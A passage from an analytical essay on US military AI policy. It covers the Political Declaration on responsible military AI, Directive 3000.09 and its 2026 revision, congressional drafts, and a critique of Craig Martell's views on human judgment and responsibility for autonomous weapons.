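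The revised text has ten measures. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprinted the text with a commentary that connects four of the measures to US policy: lawful use to the department's directive on its law of war programme, senior oversight to Directive 3000.09, reducing bias to the equitable principle, and appropriate care to the Pathway. The other matches in this table come from comparing the texts.

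| What states should do | Closest match in the department's policy |
|---|---|
| Have their armed forces adopt these principles | Pathway: Responsible AI governance |
| Use AI lawfully, with steps such as legal reviews | Law of war directive; Directive 3000.09: legal review |
| Have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Directive 3000.09: senior review |
| Minimise unintended bias | Equitable principle |
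| Have staff exercise appropriate care | Pathway: AI product and acquisition lifecycle |
| Make data, methods and documentation auditable by their own defence staff | Traceable principle |
| Train users to understand a system's limits and not to over-trust it | Pathway: warfighter trust and AI workforce |
| Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Reliable principle; Pathway: requirements validation |
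| Test systems throughout their lives | Reliable principle |
| Be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch systems off | Governable principle |

Countries that endorse the declaration also promise to keep discussing military AI and to promote the measures elsewhere, which fits the Pathway's tenet on working with partners. Some of the declaration's wording is almost identical to the Pentagon's. Its measure on auditing, for example, lists nearly the same methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation as the Pentagon's traceable principle.

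It is hard to check whether states follow the measures they endorse. They promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry them out, but each state can decide what is appropriate. According to Steene and Jenks, the measure on auditing gives no one outside a country's defence establishment a right to see its systems. The declaration therefore allows the secrecy that Human Rights Watch criticised in Washington.

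Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, and the number reached 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). It had risen to 54 by the first plenary meeting in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

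The CDAO's connection to the declaration seems mainly indirect, through the principles and the Pathway. Shawn Steene, who helped develop the declaration, advised the policy office on autonomous weapons. He and Jenks credit civilian and military staff in the Defense and State Departments, along with allies, but name neither the CDAO nor Martell. Martell's staff may well have commented on drafts, but there is no good evidence that he wrote or negotiated any of the declaration.

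### Where the rules stand in late 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. No revised version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

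In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable. It does not mention the AI Ethical Principles or the Pathway. It is therefore unclear whether the revision will keep paragraph 1.2.f or the CDAO's duties under the directive.

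Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, worried about the deadline. In a 12 June letter, he asked Hegseth whether the department had properly analysed how changes might increase the risk to American troops, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons.

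Congress may put parts of the directive into law, which would make them harder for a future secretary to remove. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense authorization bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would:

- write the existing review process into law
- require ways for people to supervise and stop a weapon, and to take manual control
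- require records of how a weapon selected its targets
- create a database of failures and near misses
- prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the draft is far from the ban that Human Rights Watch wants. The draft would have the operational testing office check that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also does not settle what "appropriate" means. The committee lists features that a weapon must have, but NOTUS noted that the text does not describe the human judgment itself. The full Senate had not taken up the bill when NOTUS reported on it in June.

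The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would address a gap, because software that draws up a list of targets can influence who dies as much as the software in a missile, even if a person fires every shot.

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies that supply AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department responded in February and March with what the association called "unprecedented coercive actions".

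Current US support for the Political Declaration is unclear. Trump's June memorandum, which replaced an earlier national security memorandum on AI and its related guidance, does not mention the declaration. It directs the State Department to work with allies on threats from foreign AI but does not instruct it to promote shared rules for military use. Because the declaration is not binding, the United States could stop promoting it without formally withdrawing.

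## What Martell says about human judgment

Directive 3000.09 does not define "appropriate" human judgment. In speeches and interviews since 2023, Martell has focused on the related question of who is responsible when a machine gets something wrong. He says it is the person who chose to use the machine. He expects that person to understand the machine's limits, but not necessarily to approve everything it does.

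### His statements from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, Martell told a military technology conference in Baltimore that he was "scared to death" of generative AI, as Breaking Defense reported. He explained the remark on 7 August in his first television interview as CDAO, with CNN (2023). He said that the science excited him, but that people tend to believe anything that sounds authoritative, as language models do even when they are wrong.

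The interviewer, Christiane Amanpour, also asked about autonomous weapons. Martell replied that "there's always a responsible human who makes the decision". Amanpour twice took this to mean a human in the loop. Martell neither used the phrase nor corrected her. When she asked what this human would do, he talked about training and then about his car. He trusts its adaptive cruise control and accepts that he is responsible if the car crashes. He leaves the lane-keeping system off because it makes the car bounce between the lines and steers it towards trucks.

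Martell was also unsure whether the department had released the update of its 2012 policy, although the new Directive 3000.09 had come out more than six months earlier. He called the update "the responsible AI work", so he may have had another document in mind.

Four days later, Martell asked an audience at the hacker convention DEF CON to help find out how language models break. According to VentureBeat, he said "I need five nines", meaning 99.999% accuracy, if a soldier asks a model how to set up new equipment. In his September testimony to the House, Martell used "human fail-safe" to mean a way to report faults and disengage a system. He did not promise in that testimony that a person would approve each action.

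His position became clearer that November, when the Associated Press examined Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles, including drones, by 2026. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that experts expected faster computing to reduce people to supervisors. Martell said there would always be a "responsible agent" who had trained with the system and knew its limits, however autonomous it was. "That will never not be the case," he added, according to Newsday's copy of the report. In a separate Associated Press interview, also in Newsday, the reporter asked him whether people would eventually be able to do little more than abort missions. He answered with the car example again, and neither accepted nor rejected the prediction.

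Martell finally addressed human judgment in February 2024, two months before he left office. At a symposium his office had organised, he asked whether a person would always be in the loop for each decision by an autonomous system. "I don't think that's possible anymore," he answered, according to The Washington Times (2024). He told the newspaper that someone would still understand the technology's boundaries and take responsibility for deploying it.

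Martell then joined the data security company Cohesity as chief technology officer, and became its chief AI officer after it acquired Veritas in December 2024, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry *Craig H. Martell*. He kept to the same themes in the 2025 Expert Insights podcast *What AI Really Is, And Isn't*. He said language models are "guaranteed to be sometimes wrong" and that he prefers the word "error" to "hallucination", a term that suggests a mind has misread its own signals.

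In June 2025, the weapons maker Lockheed Martin (2025) announced Martell as its chief technology officer, a move also covered in Washington Technology's *Lockheed hires former Pentagon AI lead as tech chief* (2025). At an aerospace forum in Orlando, apparently in early 2026, he said that "the onus of the output is still our responsibility", according to Aerospace America's *In the Race Against China, U.S. AI Leadership Depends on High-Quality Data*. In March 2026, he told an Axios summit that the military should focus on people and machines working together rather than on fully autonomous weapons. He said of the user's responsibility, "If it gets it wrong, my fault", as quoted in a short summary of Axios's story, AInauten News' *Lockheed Martin's Martell says warfare requires human-machine teamwork* (2026).

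### A responsible person is not a human in the loop

The two ideas are easy to confuse because both put a person somewhere near the machine. Colonel Matt Strohmeyer, speaking at the same February 2024 symposium as Martell, distinguished three arrangements. The Washington Times illustrated them with these examples:

| Arrangement | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human is the loop | Every step of the task | An employee collects information by phone and email, then makes the slides |
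| Human in the loop | Makes the decision after software has done part of the work | Israel's Iron Dome predicts a rocket's path, and a person decides whether to intercept it |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can override the machine | A ship's defences detect and fire at missiles without an order |

Someone can be responsible in Martell's sense under all three arrangements, and also for a munition that nobody can call back after launch. His requirement therefore restricts machines much less than requiring a human in the loop does, though the person must understand more. Martell would presumably object to an operator who pressed "approve" all day without understanding the software.

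On CNN, Martell said the department did not imagine machines making "these sorts of decisions on their own". Six months later he said it was no longer possible to have a human in the loop for every decision. The two statements are compatible if the decision he reserved for humans was whether to use the weapon at all. CNN's viewers, though, would probably have understood him to mean the decision to fire.

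Martell wants a human in the loop for some work. On the podcast he said that when lawyers use AI to search a company's records, a person must still check that it found the right ones. There is often very little time for such a check when a missile is incoming. But many military decisions, such as drawing up a list of targets for the next day, are closer to the legal search, where there is usually time.

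### Testing the argument

Put together, Martell's statements make an argument with four steps:

1. An AI model is a statistical system, so it will sometimes be wrong.
2. How often it is wrong depends on the use.
3. Its users must therefore train with it until they know when it works and when it fails.
4. Whoever then deploys it answers for its errors.

The first step is sound in practice, though "guaranteed" is a little strong, because a model that chooses at random between two correct phrasings is probabilistic and still right every time. The trouble comes from cases that differ from the model's training data, which are common in war.

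Martell often goes further, claiming that scaling up statistics will not produce a thinking machine. On the podcast he borrowed an argument from the philosopher John Searle that a simulated brain is not an artificial brain, so a conscious machine would probably need something that works the way brains do. He was less certain than his slogans suggest, and allowed that sentience "might just be statistics", a question that no performance test can settle.

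His claim that language models cannot reason is easier to test, and it looks weaker now than when he made it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. For the best models, that time was about an hour in early 2025, around when Martell recorded the podcast, and it has since grown to many hours. A program that can complete tasks that long is reasoning in any sense that matters to an employer, whether or not it is conscious.

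None of this weakens Martell's argument about reliability. The ability to think doesn't make something reliable, since people make mistakes and a pocket calculator hardly ever does. METR's headline measure also uses a success rate of 50%, far below five nines (99.999%). A model can therefore handle much longer tasks and still be too unreliable for a short one where an error could kill someone.

The second step is the strongest. On the podcast Martell cited research that found language models wrong 17% of the time in some fields and 30% in others. Those rates describe older models, but an error rate that is tolerable in the first draft of an advertisement would still be disastrous in instructions for handling explosives. In his House testimony he wrote that each use needs its own data, algorithms and measures of success. This applies to weapons too. Tests of a radar-hunting munition over open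 desert reveal little about how it behaves above a town with a civilian airport, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the testers missed.

Training, the third step, is less dependable than Martell makes it sound. If an operator takes a system through 60 realistic, independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that a system meets the five-nines standard would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. No operator can run that many trials, so the "justified confidence" Martell wants has to come largely from test data that other people collect. Newsday's copy of the Replicator report cites a National Academy of Sciences finding that standards for such testing were immature.

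Software updates add to the problem. Limits that a soldier learned in spring may not be the limits of the version installed in autumn.

The car is also a poor analogy for many weapons. Martell himself said on the podcast that drivers notice a self-driving car's mistakes at once and already know how to use the brake. Mistakes in a language model's paragraph are harder to catch, because the reader may need expertise to see them. Someone who has launched a munition that searches for half an hour may be worse off than the driver or the reader, because they can neither see the error nor stop the munition.

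The last step does not follow from the other three, which show only why a user should be careful. Whether the user should answer for every error is a moral and legal question. It also matters who "deploys" a weapon. With the munition, it could be the officials who approved it for use, the commander who chose the area or the operator who launched it. Martell's phrase about having "trained well with the system" best fits the operator, who may have had the least choice.

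### Approval in seconds

Critics of military AI doubt that a human decision is worth much if the person has only seconds to make it. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, and 90 are correct. An operator who approves them all lets through ten mistakes. One who rejects ten at random stops, on average, one mistake and loses nine valid targets. The operator improves on the software only with enough time and information to tell valid targets from mistakes.

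Martell's fear of machines that seem authoritative supports this objection. People who believe a chatbot because it writes well may also believe a targeting system because it displays a confidence score. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) describes how such scores and layers of procedure can work as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act.

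Martell's best reply would be that a commander can exercise judgment before launch, as Directive 3000.09 allows. The commander may have hours to set the weapon's limits, and can refuse to use it where civilians are likely to be present. This suits the ship's missile defence, but it works less well when the situation can change after launch, for example if an ambulance parks beside the radar.

Jane Pinelis, Martell's former chief of AI assurance, told the Associated Press that the Defense Department was still assuming it had time to be rigorous. If it had to act before it was ready, she said, "somebody is going to be forced to make a decision". That person would be formally responsible but would lack the justified confidence that Martell says such a person will always have.

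### Who takes the blame

The other worry is that blaming the user protects the company that made the system. AInauten News called Martell's position "a neat liability transfer" from the contractor to the soldier. Lockheed Martin, his current employer, has an obvious interest in that arrangement. But Martell said much the same on CNN in 2023, when he worked for the Pentagon, its customer, so Lockheed Martin's interests can't explain where the idea came from.

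At DEF CON, Martell also wanted to use agreed standards of accuracy to push companies into building better models, and in Orlando he advised companies to build validation into their AI systems. He does not seem to have explained what a company owes when its weapon fails because of a defect the user could not have found. Drivers are responsible for how they use cruise control, but few people would conclude that a carmaker may therefore sell faulty brakes. Responsibility can be shared, so a commander's admission of fault should not end an inquiry into the contractor.

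Martell's defenders can reply that commanders already answer for weapons they do not steer. An officer who orders an artillery shot is responsible for it, even though nobody guides an ordinary shell after it leaves the gun. Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* (2026) points out that states remain liable for wrongful acts and individuals can still be prosecuted for war crimes, but it also raises the concern that military AI spreads decisions among so many people that nobody is clearly responsible for the result.

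The comparison with artillery holds only up to a point. A gunner knows roughly how far a shell may stray, but an autonomous munition's mistakes depend on what it encounters, and some may be impossible to foresee. Some philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, because it seems unfair to blame a person who could neither predict nor prevent the error. Martell's car example implies that anyone who chooses to use an imperfect machine accepts the risk. That is reasonable if the person knew the risk and was free to refuse. A junior operator under orders may have had neither that knowledge nor that freedom, so it would often be fairer to hold responsible the commander who set the limits or the officials who approved the weapon.
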